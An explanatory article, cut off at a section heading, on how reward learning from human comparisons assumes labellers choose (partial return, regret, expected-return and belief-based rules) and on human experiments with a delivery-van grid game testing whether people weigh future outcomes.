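# Do people weigh expected future outcomes when they compare two courses of action? The evidence and what it means for reward learning

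## The question and the rules people might follow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward that captures what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person instead watches many pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the clip they prefer from each pair. An algorithm works out a reward that would explain these choices, and the agent then trains on that reward. Researchers have used RLHF on simulated robots, game-playing programs and image generators, and it is a standard step in building chatbots.

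Inferring people's goals from their choices between clips requires an assumption about how they choose. The usual assumption is that they add up the good and bad things that happen in each clip and tend to choose the one with the larger total. But a clip often stops before the outcome is clear, with a car heading for a wall or a chess player a queen ahead, and a viewer may well judge it by what they think happens next. Whether people do this, and what future they have in mind, matters because an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule can learn a reward that doesn't match the person's goals.

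### Why the algorithm needs a rule

The labeller is the person who compares the clips, and the learner is the algorithm that draws conclusions from the labeller's choices. The learner receives the choices but not the goals behind them, so it needs a choice model, an assumed rule that specifies how the labeller's goals determine the probability of choosing one clip over another.

Suppose a labeller watches a robot walk towards a door in one clip and away from it in another, and picks the first. The choice seems to show that they want the robot at the door. But a labeller who wants the robot as far from the door as possible, and who reliably picks the worse clip, would make the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more data will not reveal which goal a labeller has. They describe a person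 as a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

Favouring simple explanations does not rule out such silly planners either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that pairs of goals and silly planners are among the simplest explanations available, and that reversing both the goals and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how people choose that they cannot learn from watching people.

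The problem is milder when people are sensible but misinformed. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled agents on a small grid map who hold false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently. They found that a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences. For example, someone who walks to a closed bakery may like that bakery best, or may not know that it is closed.

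### Segments, rewards and the S-shaped curve

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which models a task as states and actions. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a next state. Transitions are deterministic if every action has only one possible result, and stochastic if chance plays a part. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as states and actions without rewards, because the rewards exist only in the labeller's mind. A reward function $r$ gives each step a number for how much it serves the labeller's goals.

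The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward one can expect from that state onward. It depends on the policy the actor follows. $V^*$ is the value under the best possible policy, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value under some other policy $\pi$.

Researchers cut behaviour into segments for practical reasons. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that two drives that last for hours are hard to compare, and that many short comparisons yield more information than a few long ones for the same total viewing time. But cutting also creates the problem, because it separates actions from their consequences.

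Every rule described below gives each segment a score, $f$, and feeds the difference between two scores into the same curve:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller chooses segment $\sigma_1$ over segment $\sigma_2$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Each extra point of advantage multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a lead of 4 points gives odds of roughly 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. This is the logistic choice rule. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard rule, and computer scientists often call it the Boltzmann model. *Lecture 8* of RLHF Book's course on training language models uses it as the basis of reward modelling.

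Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the rule with an added coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the scores and represents how reliably the person picks the better option. They also justify the rule's form. If we assume only that a person settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best, this rule gives the least committal distribution over their choices. A wider margin means a smaller $\beta$. The probabilities in a worked example depend on $\beta$. With a 4-point lead, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option is 0.98 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 0.25$. That option remains the more likely choice for any positive $\beta$.

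The algorithm learns by searching for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choices people made. A model that assigns 0.5 to each option in every pair scores 0.69. A model that assigns 0.98 to one option scores 0.02 when the labeller chooses that option and about 4 when the labeller chooses the other, so confident errors raise the loss sharply. Researchers can also use this loss to compare the rules themselves, if they know the rewards in advance.

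### Adding up what happened

A robot stands four steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and every step gives a reward of −1, so a robot that takes the shortest path from a state $d$ steps away collects a total of $10 - d$. The starting state is therefore worth 6. In segment A the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away.

The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it:

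$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Both segments take two steps, so both score −2 and the rule gives A a probability of 0.5. Under partial return, a labeller has no reason to prefer a robot that has covered half the distance to its goal over one that is now six steps away.

In other cases, partial return conflicts with most people's intuition. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, because the scrape has lowered the second car's reward and the imminent crash has not yet lowered the first car's.

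The rule is easy to compute and is the most common one in the field. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising it in 2017, and as late as August 2026 Assmus and colleagues wrote that most of the literature assumes it. The main alternative in current work is regret, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats these two as the mainstream options.

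### Counting what comes next

The smallest repair is to add a term for the future. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $s_T$ is the last state of the segment and $V$ is what the labeller believes that state is worth. Segment A ends two steps from the goal, in a state worth 8, and scores −2 + 8 = 6. Segment B ends six steps away, in a state worth 4, and scores −2 + 4 = 2. The difference of 4 gives A a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

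The belief need not be correct. Suppose the labeller wrongly thinks that a gate stands one step beyond the end of B and leads straight to the goal. They now believe B ends in a state worth 9, so it scores 7 against 6 for A, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.27 even though the labeller's goal has not changed. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a treasure hunt on a grid. A labeller who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, has good reason to like a robot that walks into a dead end. They want a learner to separate the labeller's goals from their beliefs. A chess player may nearly always prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because they expect it to lead to a win, so a learner should conclude that they value winning.

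The change in expected return also subtracts what the labeller could have expected at the outset:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

The values are now correct for the best behaviour, so the imaginary gate no longer affects the scores. Segment A scores 6 − 6 = 0 and segment B scores 2 − 6 = −4. The difference is again 4, and the probability is again 0.98.

Subtracting the first state's value makes no difference here because both segments start in the same place, but it matters a good deal when the starting places differ. Suppose one robot starts one step from the goal and moves two steps away, while a second starts eight steps from the goal and moves two steps closer. The first ends three steps from the goal with a bootstrapped return of 5, and the second ends six steps from it with a bootstrapped return of 2. If people compare bootstrapped returns, they would prefer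 the first robot's segment with probability 0.95. Measured by change in expected return, the first robot lost 4 points and the second lost none, so people would prefer the second robot's segment with probability 0.98. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people overlook the starting point, so they also tested a version without it.

Some researchers now simulate human labellers by generating labels from the change in expected return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in its experiments, on the grounds that labels from partial return do not match human judgements.

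### Judging the decisions

Regret, the rule that Knox and colleagues proposed, scores the decisions in a segment. It has nothing to do with the emotion. For each action it asks how much expected reward the agent gave up by not doing the best thing available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

$Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The score $f$ is negative regret, which Marklund and Van Roy call the cumulative advantage. In segment B, the robot starts in a state worth 6, receives a reward of −1 and lands in a state worth 5. Its first step is therefore worth 4, which gives a regret of 2, and its second step adds another 2, for a total of 4. Both steps in A are the best available, so its regret is 0, and the predicted probability of choosing A is again 0.98. In the human choices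 that Knox and colleagues collected, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

Regret and change in expected return give identical numbers for a deterministic robot, but they can differ in a lottery. A ticket costs 1 and pays 50 with a chance of 1 in 100, so a buyer loses half a point on average and the better decision is not to buy. Suppose a labeller compares a segment in which the agent buys a ticket and wins with one in which it keeps its money. Nothing follows the draw, so there is no future value to count. Partial return and change in expected return both give the winning segment 49 and the other 0, so under either rule the labeller is almost certain to prefer the winning segment. Under regret, the probability of preferring it is only 0.38, because buying carries a regret of 0.5 and not buying a regret of 0. A losing ticket has the same regret as a winning one,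 since the decision was the same.

The right answer depends on how the labeller understands the question. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the appeal of its outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the two kinds of answer carry different information. A learner can infer from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake, so it would know more with both kinds than with either alone.

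To apply the regret rule, a labeller must know, at least roughly, what the best possible behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues concede that labellers are less likely to know this when they lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy object more strongly, noting that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people cannot make well themselves.

### Judging this particular agent

The last rule drops the assumption of perfect behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that labellers score each action by how well they think this agent will act once training is over:

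$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ Q^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi_b}(s_t) \right]$$

The policy $\pi_b$ is the one the labeller imagines. Dandekar and colleagues also include a discount factor, which shrinks later terms, and a coefficient like $\beta$; both equal 1 here. If the labeller imagines a robot that always takes the shortest way to the goal, the belief-based model gives A a probability of 0.98, as regret does. If they imagine one that will stand still wherever it is, without penalty, then every state is worth 0, each step counts as −1, and the two segments tie at 0.5. So a labeller can look ahead, expect no further reward or penalty, and choose exactly as partial return predicts.

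Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a long road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a clumsy one. A labeller who knows the driver is clumsy therefore has good reason to prefer the long road, even if the car in the clip drove along the cliff without trouble.

Assmus and colleagues use a rule that they place between partial return and regret. The labeller adds up the rewards in the segment and then extrapolates the observed policy, with bounded error. They argue that this demands less of the labeller than regret does, because the labeller needs only a rough sense of where the current behaviour leads, which the clips can provide, and doesn't need to know the best way to do the task.

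| Rule | What the score counts | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing the winning ticket over no ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards inside the segment | 0.50 | Almost 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards inside, plus what the labeller thinks the last state is worth | 0.98, or 0.27 with the imaginary gate | Almost 1 |
| Change in expected return | Rewards inside, plus the true value of the last state, minus that of the first | 0.98 | Almost 1 |
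| Regret | Expected reward lost through poor actions, with the sign reversed | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Belief-based model | How good each action is for the agent the labeller imagines | 0.98 for a perfect robot, 0.50 for one that stands still | 0.38 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules they compare differ only in the statistic they compute from a segment, and do not account for risk aversion, uncertainty or other kinds of human irrationality. All five rules also assume that the labeller has a settled reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites psychological research in which people often construct their preferences while answering, so how a question is asked partly shapes the answer.

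### When the rules agree

With deterministic transitions, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. When regret is summed over a segment, the values of the middle states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. Regret then equals the change in expected return with its sign reversed. If both segments also begin in the same state, that state's value cancels from the comparison, and bootstrapped return makes the same predictions as these two rules, provided the labeller's values are correct. The belief-based model does too if the labeller believes that the agent will act optimally. When all these conditions hold, the four rules can't be distinguished from any number of choices.

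The belief-based model agrees with bootstrapped return in a wider range of cases. If transitions are deterministic and both courses of action start in the same state, the two agree for any agent the labeller imagines, as long as the value added at the end is that agent's value.

Partial return agrees with the other rules under narrower conditions. It does so when both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends, because no future remains to count. Marklund and Van Roy add that bootstrapped return and partial return always agree on segments that end in the same state, since the labeller adds the same value to both segments.

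These overlaps limit what an experiment can show. Knox and colleagues gathered human choices in a deterministic task. Those choices can be used to compare partial return with regret, but not to tell whether the labellers were judging the agent's decisions or its prospects.

### Three questions

"Do people weigh expected future outcomes?" combines three questions that need different evidence. One is whether people consider the future at all. Partial return is the only rule under which they do not. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished stretch of behaviour by mentally extending it towards a likely ending, and that their preference can reverse when they expect a bad one.

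The answer may be a matter of degree. Knox and colleagues write a general score with a separate weight on each ingredient:

$$f(\sigma) = w_0 V^*(s_0) + w_1 \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + w_2 V^*(s_T)$$

Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give partial return, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the change in expected return. A labeller's weights might well fall between these. Choices on a single pair like A and B cannot identify the weights, because a labeller who gives the future a quarter of its proper weight and one who gives it full weight but is four times as erratic both choose A with probability 0.73. Identifying them requires pairs that also differ in partial return. A labeller might also choose A without forecasting anything, simply because they remember the last frame best. People tend to give the end of an experience too much weight when they judge the whole, and the RLHF survey warns that this could affect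 comparisons of video clips.

If people do look ahead, they must imagine some agent acting in that future. Under the regret and change-in-expected-return rules, it is an ideal agent. Assmus and colleagues use the agent shown in the clip. Dandekar and colleagues use the agent after training, but leave open what labellers actually imagine, which may be the agent's present behaviour as they perceive it, similar agents they have met before, or a guess at the best such a machine could do. To find out, an experimenter has to change what labellers believe about the agent while keeping the clips the same.

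The remaining question is whether the expectations are correct. A labeller can be wrong about the agent, as when they trust a clumsy driver on the cliff road, or wrong about the world, as in the gate example. The second kind of error is awkward for a learner, since a labeller who prefers B because of the gate looks just like one who wants the robot to stay away from the goal. Pairs of segments that end in the same state can separate the two labellers, because the gate then adds the same amount to each side. If only one segment passes through the goal, the labeller who believes in the gate will tend to choose it, and the one who wants the robot kept away will tend to choose the other.

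## People comparing routes whose rewards are known

Researchers can compare the rules on real choices only if they know the labeller's reward function. Knox and colleagues therefore invented a small driving game, taught people what everything in it was worth, and asked them to compare short clips of play. They released the work in 2022 and published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

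### The delivery task

The player drives a van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Subjects saw the rewards as US dollars:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50, and the game ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the game ends |
| Moving on white road | −1 |
| Moving on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1 on top of the road cost |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1 on top of the road cost |

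Coins stay in place after they are collected, but a coin at most covers the cost of the move, so circling around one never makes a profit. If the van tries to drive into a house or off the edge, it stays where it is and the move still costs fuel. No outcome depends on chance. The most profitable plan from every cell ends at the destination.

Subjects alternated between reading instructions and driving the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two features of the game. The instructions described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome and did not use the words "reward" or "return". Subjects finished training by playing two full games on the map used in the experiment. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, nearly all three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted "same"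 as half a vote for each clip.

Bad driving is easy to spot on the map, but the best route is hard to work out from most cells. Hatgis-Kessell explains in *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, an honours thesis on the same experiment, that the team designed the map this way to test the regret rule where people often can't recognise the best behaviour.

The subjects were people in the United States with a good record on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the 143 who took part, Knox and colleagues dropped 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the game. They dropped another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, covering 1,245 different pairs. These exclusions removed almost two thirds of the subjects, so the results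 describe people who had understood the game. The sheep criterion does not obviously favour either rule, because the crash happens inside the clip and partial return counts it too.

The team listed every possible three-move clip, which gave nearly 30 million pairs, and deliberately picked many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different clips. This makes the two rules easier to tell apart, but the size of the gap between them depends partly on that selection.

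### Holding the takings fixed

Because nothing in the game depends on chance, the difference in regret between two clips splits into two parts. One is the difference in partial return. The other is the difference in the change in state value, $\Delta V = V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$, which measures how much the van's prospects improved or worsened between the start of the clip and its end:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \left[\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right] + \left[\Delta V(\sigma_1) - \Delta V(\sigma_2)\right]$$

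If people compare clips by partial return, the change in state value should not predict which clip they choose among pairs with the same difference in partial return.

Suppose one van drives three cells along plain road and spends $3, while another drives three cells, finds a coin in the last one and spends a net $2. If the plain-road van was driving towards the destination and the coin van was driving away, the plain-road van's state value rose by $3 and the coin van's fell by $3. If they swap directions, the plain-road van's state value falls by $3 and the coin van's rises by only $2, because its starting state value already included the coin. Partial return predicts that people are slightly less likely to choose the plain-road van in both cases, because it ends up $1 behind. Regret predicts that people will usually choose whichever van is driving towards the destination.

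Knox and colleagues ran this test separately on pairs of clips whose earnings differed by $1 and by $2. Only these two differences had more than 30 comparisons and useful pairs on both sides of the regret rule's tipping point. They measured how closely the change in state value was related to people's choices using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.3 or more in both groups, with p below 0.0001.

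So the takings inside the clip can't fully explain people's choices. But a correlation of 0.3 is moderate, and the p-value somewhat overstates the certainty because a standard rank correlation treats every choice as independent, and each person made about 36 of them. The test also combines the first and last states, so it doesn't show whether people cared about where the van started, where it ended up, or both.

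### How well each rule predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues next compared the rules by their cross-entropy loss. They fitted one number per rule, a scale factor that does the same job as $\beta$, on nine tenths of the data and tested the rule on the remaining tenth, rotating until every tenth had served as the test. They also fitted the weighted score from the previous section, a more flexible rule with separate weights on first-state value, partial return and last-state value. A loss converts back into a probability as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the answer that people actually gave:

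| Rule | Cross-entropy loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Separate weights on the three ingredients | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts a single choice only very slightly better than partial return does, but the difference adds up over 1,812 choices. If we treat the choices as independent, the whole set of answers is roughly $10^{37}$ times as probable under regret as under partial return. Partial return achieves half of the flexible rule's improvement over guessing, and regret achieves about five sixths.

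Even the best of these rules leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because no rule of this kind can get a loss below 0.69 on a "same" answer, and a rule that gives everyone the same probability must do badly on one of the answers when two people disagree about a pair. Careless clicking doesn't seem to be the main reason. Knox and colleagues tried adding a constant chance of a random answer to each rule, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, and were surprised that this didn't lower any of the losses. The rest may come from differences between people, misjudged routes, or something about the clips that isn't covered by the three ingredients.

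### How much the future counted

The weights in the flexible rule bear directly on whether looking ahead is a matter of degree. On average they came out as follows:

| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | −0.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Rescaled so that partial return is 1 | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Partial return rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
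| Change in expected return | −1 | 1 | 1 |

People gave a dollar that the van could still expect to earn nearly as much weight as a dollar it had already earned in the clip. If the same weights applied to segments A and B in the previous section, the probability that people would choose the robot that approaches the goal would be 0.78, compared with 0.50 under partial return and 0.98 under the rules that look ahead.

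The fitted weight on the first state is about half its weight in regret. Knox and colleagues conclude that people considered the van's starting prospects, but gave them less weight than the takings or the final position. They correctly stress that the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return, but the weights are also about halfway between the change in expected return and a rule that ignores the starting point.

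I would not lean hard on the exact figure of one half.

The weights are averages over 50 people, so a group in which half subtract the starting value in full and half ignore it could produce about the same number. The first and last states of a clip are also at most three moves apart, so their values are usually similar unless the game ends within the clip. This makes it hard to separate the two weights.

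### Learning the rewards back from the choices

Knox and colleagues also had a learner infer the hidden rewards from the 1,812 comparisons, by finding six numbers that together set the rewards for the map's features. The team then computed the best driving policy for the learned rewards and scored it using the true ones. A score of 1 means perfect driving, 0 means random moves, and above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

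Learning rewards under the regret model takes more computation, because the best policy changes with every new guess at the rewards. To reduce the computation, Knox and colleagues generated reward functions at random, worked out the best policy for each, and recorded which features the van would go on to meet from each cell. To estimate a state's value under a new guess, the learner applies the guessed rewards to these records and takes, roughly, the highest total. The collection covered 70 reward functions, and the team removed any policy that was also optimal for the true rewards, so that the learner wasn't given the solution in advance.

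To see how the amount of data matters, they split the comparisons at random into equal training sets and learned from each set separately:

| Comparisons per training set | Number of sets | Outcome | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 | 100 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |
| About 36 | 50 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| About 91 | 20 | Regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
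| About 181 | 10 | Both always near-optimal; regret scores higher in 7 sets | 0.028 |
| About 362 | 5 | Both always near-optimal; regret scores higher in all 5 | 0.043 |
| 906 or 1,812 | 2 or 1 | Both always near-optimal; regret scores higher | No test |

The choice of rule affects whether the van drives well when there are only a few dozen comparisons. With about 180 or more, the van also drives near-optimally if the learner assumes partial return, even though partial return describes the labellers less well.

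That result depends on a second batch of pairs, which Knox and colleagues collected solely to help partial return. With only the 1,437 comparisons from the first batch, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial return learner scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. In the first batch, both vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before the game ended, if it ended at all. Adding a dollar to the reward for every move therefore raised both totals equally and didn't change the predicted choices, so partial return could not determine from these pairs whether driving costs money or earns it. If the learned rewards wrongly make driving profitable, the best plan under them is to avoid the destination and drive forever, which adds fuel costs without limit under the true rewards.

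The second batch paired clips that reach an end with clips that don't, and also paired clips that end after different numbers of moves. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs in which a van finishes early, the partial return learner fell back to −12.7 and the regret learner stayed at 0.999. This matters to anyone who trains on clips of equal length in a task that can end early, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

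The team also tried two other rules on the human data. One counts the reward collected along the route and the value of the last state but ignores the first state, and the other is the flexible rule with three weights. Regret matched or beat both at every dataset size, whether the standard was near-optimal driving or just better than random. The rule that best predicted people's choices therefore didn't produce the best driving.

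The regret model's advantage was less clear on new maps. Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 randomly generated maps with the same true rewards. The regret model did better at three of the seven dataset sizes and about equally well at the other four. In the two clearest cases, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.2), and Knox and colleagues say they cannot claim from this test that the regret model is superior.

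### What the subjects had been taught

The experiment depends on teaching people the rewards, but this probably also encourages them to look ahead. The subjects knew the aim was to maximise the van's profit, had driven the same map to the end, and could see the destination. A labeller who watches an unfamiliar robot do an unexplained task has much less information. The subjects also had no stake in the van's profits, since everyone was paid $5. The experiment shows how people apply a goal they are given, and they may treat their own goals differently.

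On a small map with a visible destination, a labeller can also choose the van that gets closer to the marker without estimating future earnings. This shortcut tends to favour the clip with the greater rise in state value. The near-equal weights on money earned and money still to come fit forecasting slightly better, because there is no particular reason why a preference for closeness would match the dollar scale. A map on which the shortest route is costly would separate the two explanations more convincingly.

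Knox and colleagues computed all state values assuming the best possible driving, which they expected people to have trouble finding on the map they used. These values predict people's choices, but the subjects may not have imagined a perfect driver. Any reasonably competent driver does better from a cell near the destination than from one far away, so the values for a good driver are correlated with those for a perfect one. Testing Marklund and Van Roy's rule, which uses the labeller's own values, would require asking people what they think each cell is worth.

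The training may have influenced the result more directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they taught the game by the 2022 procedure in a later experiment. Their practice screens showed every subject the score so far, the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the moves made, and the difference between the two best scores. That difference, labelled "opportunity cost" on the screens, is regret. If the 2022 subjects saw the same screens, they had practised with a running display of the quantity that later predicted their choices. The later experiment also asked "Which shows better behavior?", which invites subjects to judge the driving.

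The control group in that experiment may be the 2022 subjects. It consists of 50 people, 42 who compared first-batch pairs and 8 who compared second-batch pairs. Those 8 supplied 375 comparisons, which is exactly 1,812 minus the first batch of 1,437. (Knox and colleagues give 311 for the second batch, which leaves 64 comparisons unaccounted for.) The match is imperfect, because the later paper reports 1,418 comparisons in the first batch, but counting this group as a replication would be unwise.

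### Other human data

Two later control groups provide a better check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, another site for paid studies, showed them only the score so far during practice, and then asked the plainer question "Which path do you prefer?" One group had 10 people and 473 usable comparisons, and the other had 9 people and 434. Plots of the choices in both groups still show people favouring the clip with the greater rise in state value when the difference in reward collected is held constant. This makes it less likely that the "opportunity cost" display produced the original finding. However, both clips in a pair started from the same cell, so these groups can't be used to test whether people give the starting point only half its proper weight.

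The groups are small, and the same team tested them all with the same game. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment as of late 2026. Later papers, such as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and the one by Assmus and colleagues, mostly build on the finding instead of retesting it. Knox and colleagues have made the 1,812 comparisons public, so other researchers can fit alternative rules to the same choices.

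## Changing the question, the training or the display

Knox and colleagues recorded people's choices without trying to change them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could move labellers towards partial return or towards regret. In a set of experiments first released in 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they kept the rewards fixed and varied what people saw, what they had practised or what question they answered.

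Agreement is the easiest measure to read. It is the share of choices that match a rule with its randomness removed, so that it always picks the segment with the higher score. The table gives agreement in each treated group and in a control group. The last column gives the significance of the difference between the groups in cross-entropy loss under the intended rule.

| What changed | Intended rule | Agreement in control group | Agreement in treated group | Difference in loss |
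|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Not significant |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
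| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | p = 0.685 |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | p = 0.876 |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | p = 0.412 |

The p-values again treat every comparison as independent. This matters more here because, outside the display experiment, each group had only 9 or 10 people, who made up to 50 comparisons each. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, 480 comparisons carry about as much information as 140 independent ones. On that assumption, the 22-point gain from training people in partial return is still very unlikely to be due to chance, the 10-point gain from rewording the question is borderline, and the 7-point gain from training people in regret could easily be due to chance.

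### Showing people the numbers

In the display experiment, people compared pairs of clips from the delivery game, and two of the three groups also saw figures for each clip. One group of 39 saw each clip's partial return, a group of 43 saw its regret and the two values used to calculate regret, and a control group of 42 saw no figures. A second batch of pairs added 25, 22 and 8 people to these groups, respectively. Nobody told the subjects to use the figures, and all of them answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

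Agreement rose to about 75% in both treated groups. In the partial return group, the display probably made that quantity more prominent or suggested that the experimenters cared about it. It can hardly have given the subjects new information, since they knew the value of everything on the map and could add up three moves themselves. Regret is much harder to work out from the map, so the display also gave subjects in the regret group information they didn't have.

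Some of the gain arose because the groups compared different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which only one van finishes early made up 46% of the comparisons in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Many of these pairs are easy, because one van has just earned or lost $50. But even if the control group had agreed with the rule on every such pair, matching the treated groups' mix would have raised its agreement only to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret. The rest of the gain must have come from the display, unless the people in the groups differed. They may have, because the control group appears to be the 2022 subjects, in which case people were not randomly assigned to it. The team also lost its record of how many people it excluded, because of a data management error.

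Nobody could use this display in practice, because calculating the figures requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept.

### Teaching people a rule

Training doesn't have this problem, because people can learn a rule in one setting and apply it in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught 10 people to calculate partial return, under the name "score so far", and another 10 to calculate the "biggest possible final score". The second figure is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both vans in a pair started from the same cell, so this figure ranks them exactly as regret does. A control group of 10 learned only the game.

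The trained groups worked through practice calculations and then 18 practice comparisons, 12 of them with feedback. From the instructions, the partial return group also learned not to favour a van because it looked likely to score more later, and the regret group learned not to favour one merely because it was ahead so far. All three groups then compared the same 500 pairs.

In this final stage, the experimenters asked one treated group "which path has the highest score so far?" and the other which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". These questions are closer to arithmetic problems than to neutral requests for a preference. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a rule when asked to, but provides little evidence on whether training changes what they would prefer. Even so, both groups matched their rule on only about three quarters of pairs. Ties, where the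 rule favours neither path, may explain part of the shortfall.

After the labelling, the team excluded people using the same two kinds of check as in 2022. This removed 9 of 19 recruits from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game, which would improve their choices under any rule that reflects its rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group that understood the rewards better should fit both rules best, whereas each trained group fitted its own rule best. Better understanding therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the small gain from regret training.

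The survey afterwards is better evidence of people's own views. The team reminded subjects of the rule they had learned and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. People followed the instruction to ignore the future without being convinced that doing so led them to choose the better path.

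Even when people followed their training in partial return, a learner that assumed partial return often failed to find near-optimal driving from their choices. The cause seems to be a shortage of informative pairs, which had also misled the partial return learner in 2022. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reaches the destination early and the other is still driving, the learner succeeded more often.

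### Taking the rule to a new game

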